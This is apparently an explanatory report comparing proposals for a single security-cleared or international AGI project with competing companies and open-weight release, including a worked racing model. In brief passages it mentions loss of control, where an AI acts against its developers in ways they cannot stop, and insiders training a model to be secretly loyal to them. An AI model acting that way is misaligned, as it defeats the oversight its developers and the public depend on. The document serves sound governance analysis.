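# One Non-Profit, Security-Cleared Project to Build AGI, Compared with Competing Companies and Open Release

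## What is being proposed, and what is it compared with?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. Competing private companies are trying to build it, but some people think one organisation should do the work instead. In the fullest version of this proposal, that organisation has no profit motive, employs only people with government security clearances, and gives outsiders little access to what it makes. The usual historical model is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

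Some critics of the idea want several companies to keep competing, with few rules or with many. Others want developers to publish their models so that anyone can run them.

### Some terms

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The largest weight counts that developers report have stayed near a trillion for three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), though the leading companies have stopped reporting theirs. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. So much of the debate is about theft because a model that is very expensive to train can be copied for almost nothing.

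A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. People measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on a chip. Stanford HAI estimated that the world's AI compute was equivalent to 17.1 million H100 chips from the American company Nvidia, and had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the leading chips, so compute is the input to AI that a government could most realistically count and ration.

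An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and, as CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* explains, use on their own hardware. The strict definition of "open-source" also requires the code and information about the training data, and few developers release all three. Of the 95 notable 2025 models Stanford HAI counted, 4 came with open-source training code and 80 came with no training code.

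Dual-use technology has peaceful and harmful uses that are hard to separate. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or help a thief exploit it. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, in War on the Rocks, lists biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure among the misuses experts fear.

Authors set different thresholds for AGI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) writes about "transformative AI", by which he means, roughly, AGI that could profoundly affect the economy, the labour market and national security if fully deployed. His threshold is based on the system's potential effects rather than the range of tasks it can perform.

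### The four choices

People use the phrase "a Manhattan Project for AI" loosely. War on the Rocks recalls that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, when the competitors were private companies. The full proposal combines four decisions, and most arguments for or against it bear on only one of them.

"One" project can mean one in a country, one in an alliance or one in the world, and these are very different proposals. An American project that leaves a Chinese rival in place does not end the race between the two countries. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) deals with the alliance-sized case. A single project also needs exclusivity, meaning a legal or practical ban on frontier development anywhere else in its territory, because otherwise it is just another competitor.

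Then there is the question of who owns the project and what it is for. The owner could be a state, a group of states or ordinary shareholders. It could also be a non-profit, which may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to owners. Bostrom's "open global investment" model shows how far ownership and number can come apart. In one version a single listed company, which he names AGI Corp, develops AGI with the help of its host government. The government can hinder the company's competitors and agree not to enforce antitrust law against it. Private investors and governments all over the world buy shares, perhaps up to a cap of 20% for any one country. That is one project with a profit motive and no state in charge. (Bostrom takes no side on whether one such company or several would be better.)

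Nationalisation, where a government takes ownership or direct control of the developers, also doesn't require a single project. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving such a dangerous technology in the hands of oligarchs. That objection is about who owns the companies, and a government could address it by taking over five companies and running them separately.

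The third choice is whether the staff are cleared, meaning that a government has investigated them and approved them for access to secret information. A private project can also have cleared staff. In Bostrom's design, the US government could insist on vetting a private company's technical staff to counter espionage.

The last choice is what access outsiders get. They might want the weights, use of the model, or only knowledge of what the project is doing. Much of today's access is through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers without holding the weights. Developers made 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 available this way. A single project could do the same, and Forethought suggests that it might let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them.

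The table sets out four arrangements that answer the questions differently.

| Arrangement | Number of projects | Owner and purpose | Staff | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared company | One or several | Shareholders, for profit | Vetted by a government | Customers pay for use; weights stay secret |
| Open non-profit | One among several | A non-profit, for research | Whoever it hires | Anyone can download the weights |
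| Secret national programme | One in the country | The state, for national security | Vetted by a government | State bodies only |
| International laboratory that publishes | One for its member states | The member states, for science | Researchers from many countries, no secrecy clearance | Results go to everyone |

Some of these have real counterparts. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes its models. The Manhattan Project fits the third row. CERN, the European physics centre, fits the fourth, though it studies particles and does not develop frontier AI. When CERN agreed in October 2026 to build a physics model with the French company Mistral AI, its chief information officer said the results would "serve the whole physics community and be shared", CNA reported.

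These features are separable, but not every combination makes sense. Vetting staff to keep the weights from spies is wasted effort if the project then publishes the weights. A private non-profit cannot forbid others to build AGI, so making it the only project would require the state's involvement, whoever formally owns it. The number of projects also has some influence on ownership. Forethought expects fewer projects to mean closer ties to the US government, partly because the government has limited attention to divide among them.

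### The alternatives

One alternative is to let companies compete and regulate them lightly. Adam Thierer defends something close to this in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees AI as the latest in a series of technologies, especially information technologies, that have prompted calls for central management or even state ownership in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing the wealth. That pattern proves little by itself, because whether such a call is mistaken depends on the technology. Few people regret, for example, that governments kept nuclear weapons out of private hands. The economic argument is better, since competition gives companies a strong reason to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices, as Forethought also grants. But competition also rewards companies for releasing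 products before they have finished testing them.

Strict rules would let companies keep competing but change the terms. A government might require tests before release, set security standards, or block products it judges unsafe. Forethought thinks it "pretty feasible" to regulate away the bad effects of racing between western developers, and adds that competition has some good effects worth keeping. Rivals have a reason to examine each other's systems, and they may publish safety research to look responsible. They may also build safer systems, to the extent that customers want them and can tell the difference. Telling the difference is hard, because a customer who uses a model for ordinary work is unlikely to see how it behaves in rare and dangerous situations.

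Open-weight release differs from the other alternatives because it settles only the question of access, so any owner could choose it, whether a company such as Mistral, a non-profit or a government. Nobody can undo it. A developer can cut off an API customer who turns out to be building a weapon, but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Some developers attach licences that limit use to research or add other conditions, but these do not stop people who are willing to break them.

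### Who builds frontier models in late 2026

Private companies in the United States and China build today's frontier AI models. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, and in Stanford HAI's count from that list, industry alone produced 87 of the 95 models from 2025 and academia alone produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The United States had 50 and China 30. Stanford HAI's web summary, *Research and Development*, gives 59 and 35, perhaps because Epoch keeps adding models, but the ratio is about the same. "Notable" is broader than "frontier" because it includes models that are heavily cited or historically interesting, so the list probably overstates how much universities contribute to frontier models.

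Bostrom wrote in 2025 that, as far as was publicly known, no national government or international body ran a frontier project. Two programmes from 2026 might seem to make that statement out of date.

The larger programme, the Genesis Mission, is American and led by the Energy Department. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to it, for 278 projects that use AI to speed up research. The government's own page, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, also presents it as a science programme ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Applying AI to research is different from building a frontier model, which officials have left to companies. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said development will "continue to be powered by American innovators", in a statement quoted in Engadget's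 *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). When officials met six companies on 3 December, they discussed how the companies would check their own models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The European case is closer. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) announced the European Future AI Initiative on 2 December as a public-private venture. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg back it, and their laboratory will be a non-profit with a consortium of states as its shareholder, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The laboratory is meant to work on frontier models, but it is not expected to start until the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private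 sector on AI frontier research lab*.

It also looks small. The first phase should bring in over €1 billion, partly as computing time and engineering help rather than cash, and the seven states are considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year. About 11,400 chips running day and night would supply that much. If each matched an H100, they would make up less than a thousandth of the world's AI compute as Stanford HAI measured it. Leicht (2026) had written in *The Moonshot* in June that middle powers had failed for years even to get close to the frontier, and this budget seems unlikely to change that soon.

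So Bostrom's statement still holds for the United States and Europe. Less evidence is available about China, the Gulf states and India, and a secret programme anywhere would be designed to leave no public trace.

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company with the most models on Epoch's list for 2025, but he wrote that he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that he did not know, and that "it doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". He was answering questions on X over the weekend before 2 March 2026, after OpenAI had signed a contract with the Pentagon. Hours earlier, the Pentagon had blacklisted OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which had wanted guarantees against the use of its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*).

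He expressed a mild preference about ownership and doubted that it would be met. He did not say how many projects there should be, who should work on them or who should get to use the result. Futurism, which reported the exchange, went further than his words in taking him to mean that the industry should expect a threat of nationalisation.

### The outcomes

Bostrom lists a dozen aims that a governance model might serve, from democratic oversight to free enterprise, and thinks no structure can fully achieve them all. Most of the disagreement here is about five outcomes.

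Many supporters of a single project worry most about accidents and loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. The number of projects matters because of racing, which means cutting time or safety work to finish before a rival. Forethought argues that a pause would be most valuable after AI reaches human level and before it goes well beyond it. A developer with a rival close behind may feel unable to pause then.

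Theft and misuse are both risks of proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors. With one project, there are fewer security systems to attack, though the project is a more tempting target. Vetting staff guards against spies, and restricting access guards against customers with bad intentions.

The opposite worry is abuse of power, where the people in charge of AGI use it against everyone else. Forethought fears that a small group could seize permanent control. Insiders might train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and with no competing projects there would be fewer independent experts able to notice. This is the main reason Forethought guesses that a single western project would do more harm than good, though it calls this guess very uncertain.

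Speed is hard to use as a standard of comparison because people disagree about whether faster is better. Getting AGI sooner brings its benefits sooner but leaves less time to prepare. Speed relative to a rival also matters, and Forethought points out that a country that moves faster early on may build a large enough lead to slow down later, when care matters most.

How evenly the benefits are shared depends heavily on whom one counts. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project owned by the US government would leave the other 95.8% without a stake. Bostrom measures this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If 4.2% of people share something equally and the rest get nothing, the coefficient is 1 minus 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, which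 makes a company with open shareholding slightly less unequal than an American state project. The comparison is generous to the state project in assuming that every American would have an equal share. It also covers only who holds a stake. Either kind of owner could sell AGI cheaply to the whole world or keep it for a few, and that decision would probably matter more to most people than who holds a stake.

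## Who has proposed a single project, and how would each design work?

Some people who want a single AGI project would use it to slow AI down until someone knows how to make it safe, while others would use it to reach AGI before China does. People with either aim may invoke the Manhattan Project.

### One project for the whole world

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, argued for a slowdown in a *Financial Times* essay in April 2023 because he feared a "God-like" AI that people could neither understand nor control. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) reports that he asked companies to collaborate rather than compete, and to accept some government oversight. His most specific idea was "the Island", an extremely secure site, cut off from outside networks, where researchers would try to build such systems. Attempts anywhere else would be illegal. A system could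 leave the Island for commercial use once its makers had proved it safe. Hogarth cited CERN as a precedent for giving risky research to an intergovernmental body and removing the profit motive. His proposal did not include a budget or a list of member states.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, worked out a similar idea in more detail. States would sign a treaty that created one laboratory, MAGIC, and forbade everyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of compute. Hausenloy et al. suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, took about 20 times as much (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP), according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The limit would therefore have stopped companies from training models like the ones they were already selling.

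Member states would enforce the ban through cloud companies, which rent out computing power and already track each customer's use. They would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries outside the treaty. But programmers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, so members would have to keep lowering the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a compute limit might stop working if advanced models became small and cheap enough.

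MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make versions it could prove safe. It would build more capable models only after it had done so, and if it could not find a proof, it would stop and wait for new ideas. Nobody has proved a general-purpose model safe, so MAGIC might wait a long time.

Staff would go through background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", work in separate compartments, and face prison for disclosing secrets. They would also agree not to do similar work elsewhere after leaving, which seems almost redundant if nobody else may legally do it. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the plan, explicitly calls for security clearances. The site would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues would also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, because a single one might produce fewer ideas.

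Any country could join MAGIC, and the United States and China might lead it. Wide membership makes the ban more effective but makes secrets harder to keep, so the proposal would have many countries join the ban but only a few people do the research. A small state could therefore give up its right to train large models and have none of its citizens in the laboratory. In return, it would get a share of the benefits, beginning with scientific and medical results from specialised systems. MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states.

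Member states would pay for all this, but the plan has no budget or formula for dividing the cost. Hausenloy and colleagues also say openly that they do not try to show that governments would agree to the ban. This is a large omission, because without the ban MAGIC would be a slow, cautious laboratory among faster ones.

### One project for the United States

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in "IV. The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that some form of US government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. He says he is describing what will happen, not recommending it, but he also calls it the only sane option, so it is fair to count him as a supporter.

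He expects leading companies to "voluntarily" merge their efforts (the quotation marks are his) in a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. The Defense Department would deal with the companies much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, though he allows that the government might put researchers on the military payroll instead. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, where they would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Democratic allies would form a coalition around the project, and the United States would lead an effort to keep superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) out of the hands of hostile states and terrorists.

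Military uses would stay with the government. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing sold passenger jets based partly on its bomber work. So this project would have cleared staff and a near-monopoly, but its contractors would still expect to profit eventually.

Little of this had happened by 21 May 2026. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found no merger, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies, though some of his deadlines have yet to pass. Aschenbrenner expected the government to act late and then all at once, as it did with Covid in March 2020, so it is hard to fault his forecast for months of inaction before 2028.

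The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body, made a related proposal in its *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024). The first of the report's 32 recommendations is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. They define AGI as AI that at least matches humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a higher standard than doing most people's work.

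The recommendation would give the executive branch the power to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders, so suppliers would have to fill those orders first. The commissioners did not ask Congress to merge the companies or stop anyone else from building AGI, and the recommendation has no rules on staff or release. Five companies could each hold a contract and go on competing, so despite its famous name, the plan is closer to a subsidy than to a single project.

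Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, confirmed much of this in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said the programme would have to work through contracts with companies, as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". When asked about losing control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one. His answer gives a reason to care who gets AGI first, but it does not address the possibility that neither government could control it.

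Neither plan requires the government to run the work itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) covers a more extreme case, in which the US government puts all AGI development into one project under its direct control.

### A public laboratory for Europe

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a "CERN for AI". *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a plan for such a laboratory. Its first members would be the countries of the European Union and the wider European Economic Area, and trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. A board of the members' representatives would have ultimate control. Two boards of independent experts would advise it, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the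 other on building and deploying larger systems.

The laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. Most would come from the EU, member countries and companies, and the laboratory could earn more by licensing technology and renting out computing power. It would legally be a Joint Undertaking, a body the EU can set up to run research with outside partners.

Research would follow two tracks. On the open track, programme directors would fund teams in universities and companies, and would have the wide freedom that directors had at ARPA, the American defence research agency. On the other track, in-house teams would do the sensitive work. At least a quarter of spending on computing and staff would go to basic research, such as studying what happens inside a model, because the planners worry that leaders would otherwise favour quick results.

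In the opinion piece *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki estimate that the project would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on no more than five sites. The EU's existing "AI Factories" programme caps each factory's computing budget at €400 million, which Petropoulos and colleagues estimate would buy and connect about 5,000 of these chips. At the same price, 200,000 would cost about €16 billion, or roughly half the three-year budget.

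Reddel and Pataki also want a shareholder system that pays dividends from commercial models to the participating countries and companies. They say the laboratory would serve society, not shareholders. It could perhaps do that and still pay dividends, but an organisation that pays dividends is not strictly a non-profit.

The plan would also operate alongside American and Chinese developers. It aims to give Europe a developer of its own and help European companies catch up, so it would add a competitor to the race. Its supporters might reply that adding a careful developer is still worthwhile, particularly if it finds ways to make AI reliable that others then copy.

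The seven-country European Future AI Initiative is more like this laboratory than any other project governments have announced, but its first-phase budget is about a thirtieth of what the think tank thought necessary for three years.

The comparison with CERN also appeals to some people who run AI companies. At Davos in January 2026, the journalist Emily Chang asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause to give society time to adjust if all the other big companies were willing. "I think so," he said, adding that he had always dreamed that, as AGI came close, "we would maybe collaborate, you know, in a scientific way". New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the exchange from a newsletter by Robert Wright. The main obstacle is that the other companies may not be willing, and Chang's question assumed they were. Hassabis was describing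 a hope, and collaboration "in a scientific way" could mean anything from one shared laboratory to rivals publishing their safety research.

### A partnership of American allies

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, doubts that CERN is a good model for frontier AI. CERN can include rival states because particle physics has few military uses. AI has many, so he considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks the F-35 fighter is a better comparison. Lockheed Martin builds it in a programme led by the United States, and allies contribute money in return for technology, subcontracts and earlier access. (He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and extra costs.)

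Belfield's partnership would include the United States, Britain, EU countries, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic could join and still make a profit. Governments and investors would share costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield considers several voting systems but expects the American government to make the decisions and only consult everyone else. Allies could still object, or leave and take their money, chips and researchers with them.

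The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. At many government sites, staff give officials details of their finances and private lives, need permission to travel to some conferences, and work in windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield warns that rules like these would probably drive away some researchers and slow the rest.

The partnership would become exclusive gradually. Its members would agree to buy the next generation of chips in advance and use them to train a pilot model. If that went well, they would build a bigger cluster with the generation after that. Later, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else, until it moved on to newer ones. A private company could still legally train a frontier model but couldn't get the chips to do it, which would have much the same effect as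 a ban. Belfield recognises that his approach depends on frontier training continuing to need huge, concentrated computing power. If better algorithms or training spread across many sites changed that, the partnership could no longer control the frontier by controlling the newest chips.

People in member countries could use the finished model through an API. Alternatively, licensed companies or public agencies could hold the weights, adapt the model and sell access to it. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the weights or gave the model dangerous abilities. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under guard.

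He also ranks three kinds of project on seven qualities, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | What it means | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and it spreads the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Outsiders cannot steal the system | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Developers test the system rigorously before using it | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | The project does not set off a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
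| Peaceful | The project does not provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Those in charge are unlikely to turn AI on others or weaken democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | The project could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project comes first on five of the seven rows. These rankings are Belfield's judgements, and he says that specialists in AI governance disagree about them. The ranks also don't show how large the differences are, so the allied project could be much safer than a national one or only slightly safer. The last row matters more than a count of rows suggests, because even an excellent project makes nobody safer if it never happens. Private projects come first on that row because they already exist.

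The ranking for peace is also open to question. Belfield argues that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a coalition, since American leaders could not easily persuade many allies to secretly join such an attack. That seems right, but he also wants the partnership to have a clear lead and to keep China from competing at the frontier. Chinese leaders could well find a stronger coalition more threatening than a weaker America.

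### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher Will MacAskill has proposed the most detailed design. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* contains his plain-English draft of a treaty, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that states founded to run communications satellites. He says he is almost certainly wrong about the specifics, but he thinks a concrete plan is easier to criticise than a vague one. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts.

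The project would have nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that share intelligence with one another: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, because chip production depends on them. Taiwan, despite its chip industry, would not be a founder, but could invest later under the name "Chinese Taipei". Other countries, including China, could also invest, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion, though the companies would not get votes.

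Members would need permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. They would also accept checks that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The limit is fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4 and a thousand times the limit proposed for MAGIC, so it would restrict far less of the industry than MAGIC's. The organisation could change the limit as algorithms improved.

Countries outside the organisation would be "in good standing" if they respected the limit and did not attack members, for example by hacking them. They would get part of the profits and could buy access to some models. Members would cut outside countries that were not in good standing out of AI-related trade. MacAskill wants outsiders to gain from the project so that they have less reason to steal from it or race against it.

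One or more companies would do the technical work under contract, and investors would share the profits, so the project would not be a non-profit. Half the computing power would be in the United States. In MacAskill's summary of the plan, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and its leaders would have access to "kill switches" in the data centres. He suspects the United States would not accept these switches. On its page, Forethought calls for very strong information security but does not specify government clearances.

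The United States might agree to share because it would still hold most of the votes and would get money, researchers and a more secure supply of chips. Its allies also have some bargaining power. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that print advanced chips. MacAskill admits that such threats look far-fetched today, but he thinks governments might behave very differently if they believed AGI was close and that they could lose all their power by being left out.

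### The votes

Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. The treaty reserves 10% for countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. New members and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two thirds, and include choosing the company that builds AGI, deploying a model, releasing its weights, limiting the values developers may give it, and amending the treaty. The results below assume that every share carries a vote and that the eight smaller founders hold equal amounts.

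| Who votes in favour | Share | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| The United States and seven other founders | 65.1% | Passes | Fails |
| All nine founders | 67% | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |

The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone and veto major ones, but it would need another 14.7 points to pass a major decision. The other founders have only 15 points between them. If they held equal shares and no one else supported the United States, any one of them could block the decision, so New Zealand would have as much blocking power as Japan. This power would shrink as other countries bought shares, because the United States could seek their votes instead.

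However, companies' shares carry no vote, and the draft treaty does not make clear whether the two-thirds majority needed for major decisions means two thirds of all shares or only of voting shares. If it means voting shares and companies buy the whole 23%, the United States, with 52% of all shares, would hold 67.5% of the votes (52 of 77) and could pass every major decision alone. The same would be true on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%.

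MacAskill's summary contains a rule that would prevent this, but the draft treaty leaves it out. Under the summary, a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would have to persuade five others, and any four founders could block a decision, however few shares they held. The treaty also omits the kill switches and the divided weights. Under the summary, members would ban all frontier training outside the project, while the treaty lets them approve some of it. MacAskill calls the note a work in progress, so these differences may be oversights. They still matter, because one of his main aims is to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence.

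He tentatively thought the plan was desirable when he wrote it, but he has since become more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software would speed up progress only modestly. He also thinks it more likely that companies will solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what its developers intend, for ordinary commercial reasons. For him, the main attraction of a monopoly was the chance to slow down during a sudden burst of progress, and the case for one is weaker if the burst is small or companies are already making their systems safe.

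### The designs compared

MAGIC comes closest to the full proposal for one exclusive project with vetted staff, restricted access and no private owners, though its members would still share the economic gains. Most of the other designs rely on companies that expect to make money.

| Design | How many, and is it exclusive? | Is it a non-profit? | Are staff cleared? | Who gets access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
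| Hogarth's Island | One in the world; yes | Yes, run by governments | Secure site, vetting not specified | Commercial users, after proof of safety |
| MAGIC | One in the world; yes, above 10²⁴ FLOP | No private owners, but members share the gains | Yes | Members get vetted results |
| Aschenbrenner's Project | One in the United States, with allies; yes, by merger | No | Yes | The state first, civilian customers later |
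| US-China commission's programme | One programme with many contractors; no | No | Not specified | Not specified |
| CERN for AI | One public laboratory for Europe; no | Publicly controlled, but might pay dividends | Tiered security, clearances not specified | Open for some work, restricted for the rest |
| Belfield's allied partnership | One for the alliance; eventually, through chip sales | No | Yes | Users through an API or licensed bodies |
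| Intelsat for AGI | One for its members; yes, above 10²⁷ FLOP unless it gives permission | No | Strong security, clearances not specified | Paying users; members vote on releasing weights |

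## Would a single project reduce racing?

The simplest argument for a single project is that it would have nobody to race against. This is a good argument for one worldwide project, but an American or western project might end the race among companies there and worsen the race with China.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument into a simple mathematical model. Each of n teams has a random skill level between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds AI first, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

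A high μ means skill matters more than skipping precautions. If μ is 10, skipping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, while skill can add up to 10. If μ is 0.1, a team with no precautions always beats a completely safe one, however skilled the safe one is.

The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. A team therefore doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

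Suppose no team knows its own skill or any other team's. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.) The teams are then in the same position, so they all choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. To find s, imagine that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- **The gain:** The team becomes more likely to win by ε/μ. This doesn't depend on n, because with more teams there are more rivals to overtake but each is less likely to be the one in the lead. A win is worth s to the team on average and a loss is worth s × (1 − e), so winning is better by s × e. The gain is therefore ε × s × e/μ.
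- **The loss:** The team would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The loss is therefore ε/n.

While the gain is larger, every team keeps cutting its safety. They stop when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when s × e/μ = 1/n, or

s = μ/(n × e).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose 1. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

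The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the safety level. If μ and e are both 1, six teams each choose a safety level of 1/6, which gives an 83% chance of disaster. With two teams, each chooses 1/2, and the chance falls to 50%. These percentages show why fewer teams might be safer, but they aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e for AI.

### Merging five teams while a sixth remains

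Now suppose that five western teams and one Chinese team are competing, and the western teams merge, so the number of teams (n) falls from six to two. Since safety depends on n × e, the merger lowers the risk only if enmity (e) rises less than threefold. The paper caps e at 1, so it can triple only if it starts at a third or less. Here is what happens if μ is 1 and e starts at 0.3.

| Teams | Enmity | n × e | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
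|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.56 | 44% |
| Two | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| Two | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 17% |
| Two | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.56 | 44% |
| Two | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |

Average enmity can rise threefold without anyone's feelings changing. Suppose a western company's enmity is 0.1 towards each of the other four western companies and 0.9 towards the Chinese one, for an average of 0.26. After the merger its only rival is Chinese, so its average is 0.9, about three and a half times as high. The Chinese team's enmity stays at 0.9, and the average across all 15 pairs of teams rises about two and a half times, from 0.37 to 0.9. The formula assumes equal enmity, so this is a rough use of it, but the merger would still lower the risk a little. It would do much less good than the fall from six teams to two suggests, because it removes only the mild rivalries between western companies.

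### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also considered the case where every team knows every team's skill. The most skilled team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e (or 1, if that is smaller). To win, the second team would have to set its safety below the leader's by more than the lead, and at the leader's chosen safety level, the extra danger would cancel the gain. So a leader with a rival close behind takes very few precautions. With μ and e at 1, the chance of disaster is 86% for six teams and 67% for two. Surprisingly, both figures are higher than if no team knew any team's skill, including its own.

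Today's companies publish test scores and sell their models to one another's staff, so they know roughly how they compare. If this version is closer to the truth, merging helps less. When μ is smaller than e, the chance of disaster depends on (n + 1) × e, so merging six teams into two lowers it only if enmity (e) rises by a factor of less than 7/3, or about 2.3.

More teams can be safer if each team knows only its own skill, because only the weaker teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a large race. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the paper's formula gives a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.7% for six. In most of the paper's cases, though, fewer teams means less risk.

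### What the model leaves out

A lone team in this model has no reason to cut safety, so its risk is zero. That is unrealistic, because the model assumes a team can be safe if it is willing to go slowly. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI completely safe, so a monopoly could take its time and still make a terrible mistake.

The model also assumes that a merged team is no more skilled than any other, although a real one would pool its members' chips and researchers. It further assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality any developer with a dangerous enough system could, which is another reason to want fewer developers.

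*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the threat of a very large shared disaster might not make everyone careful. In its model, if the reward for coming first is large enough, players race however large the disaster would be.

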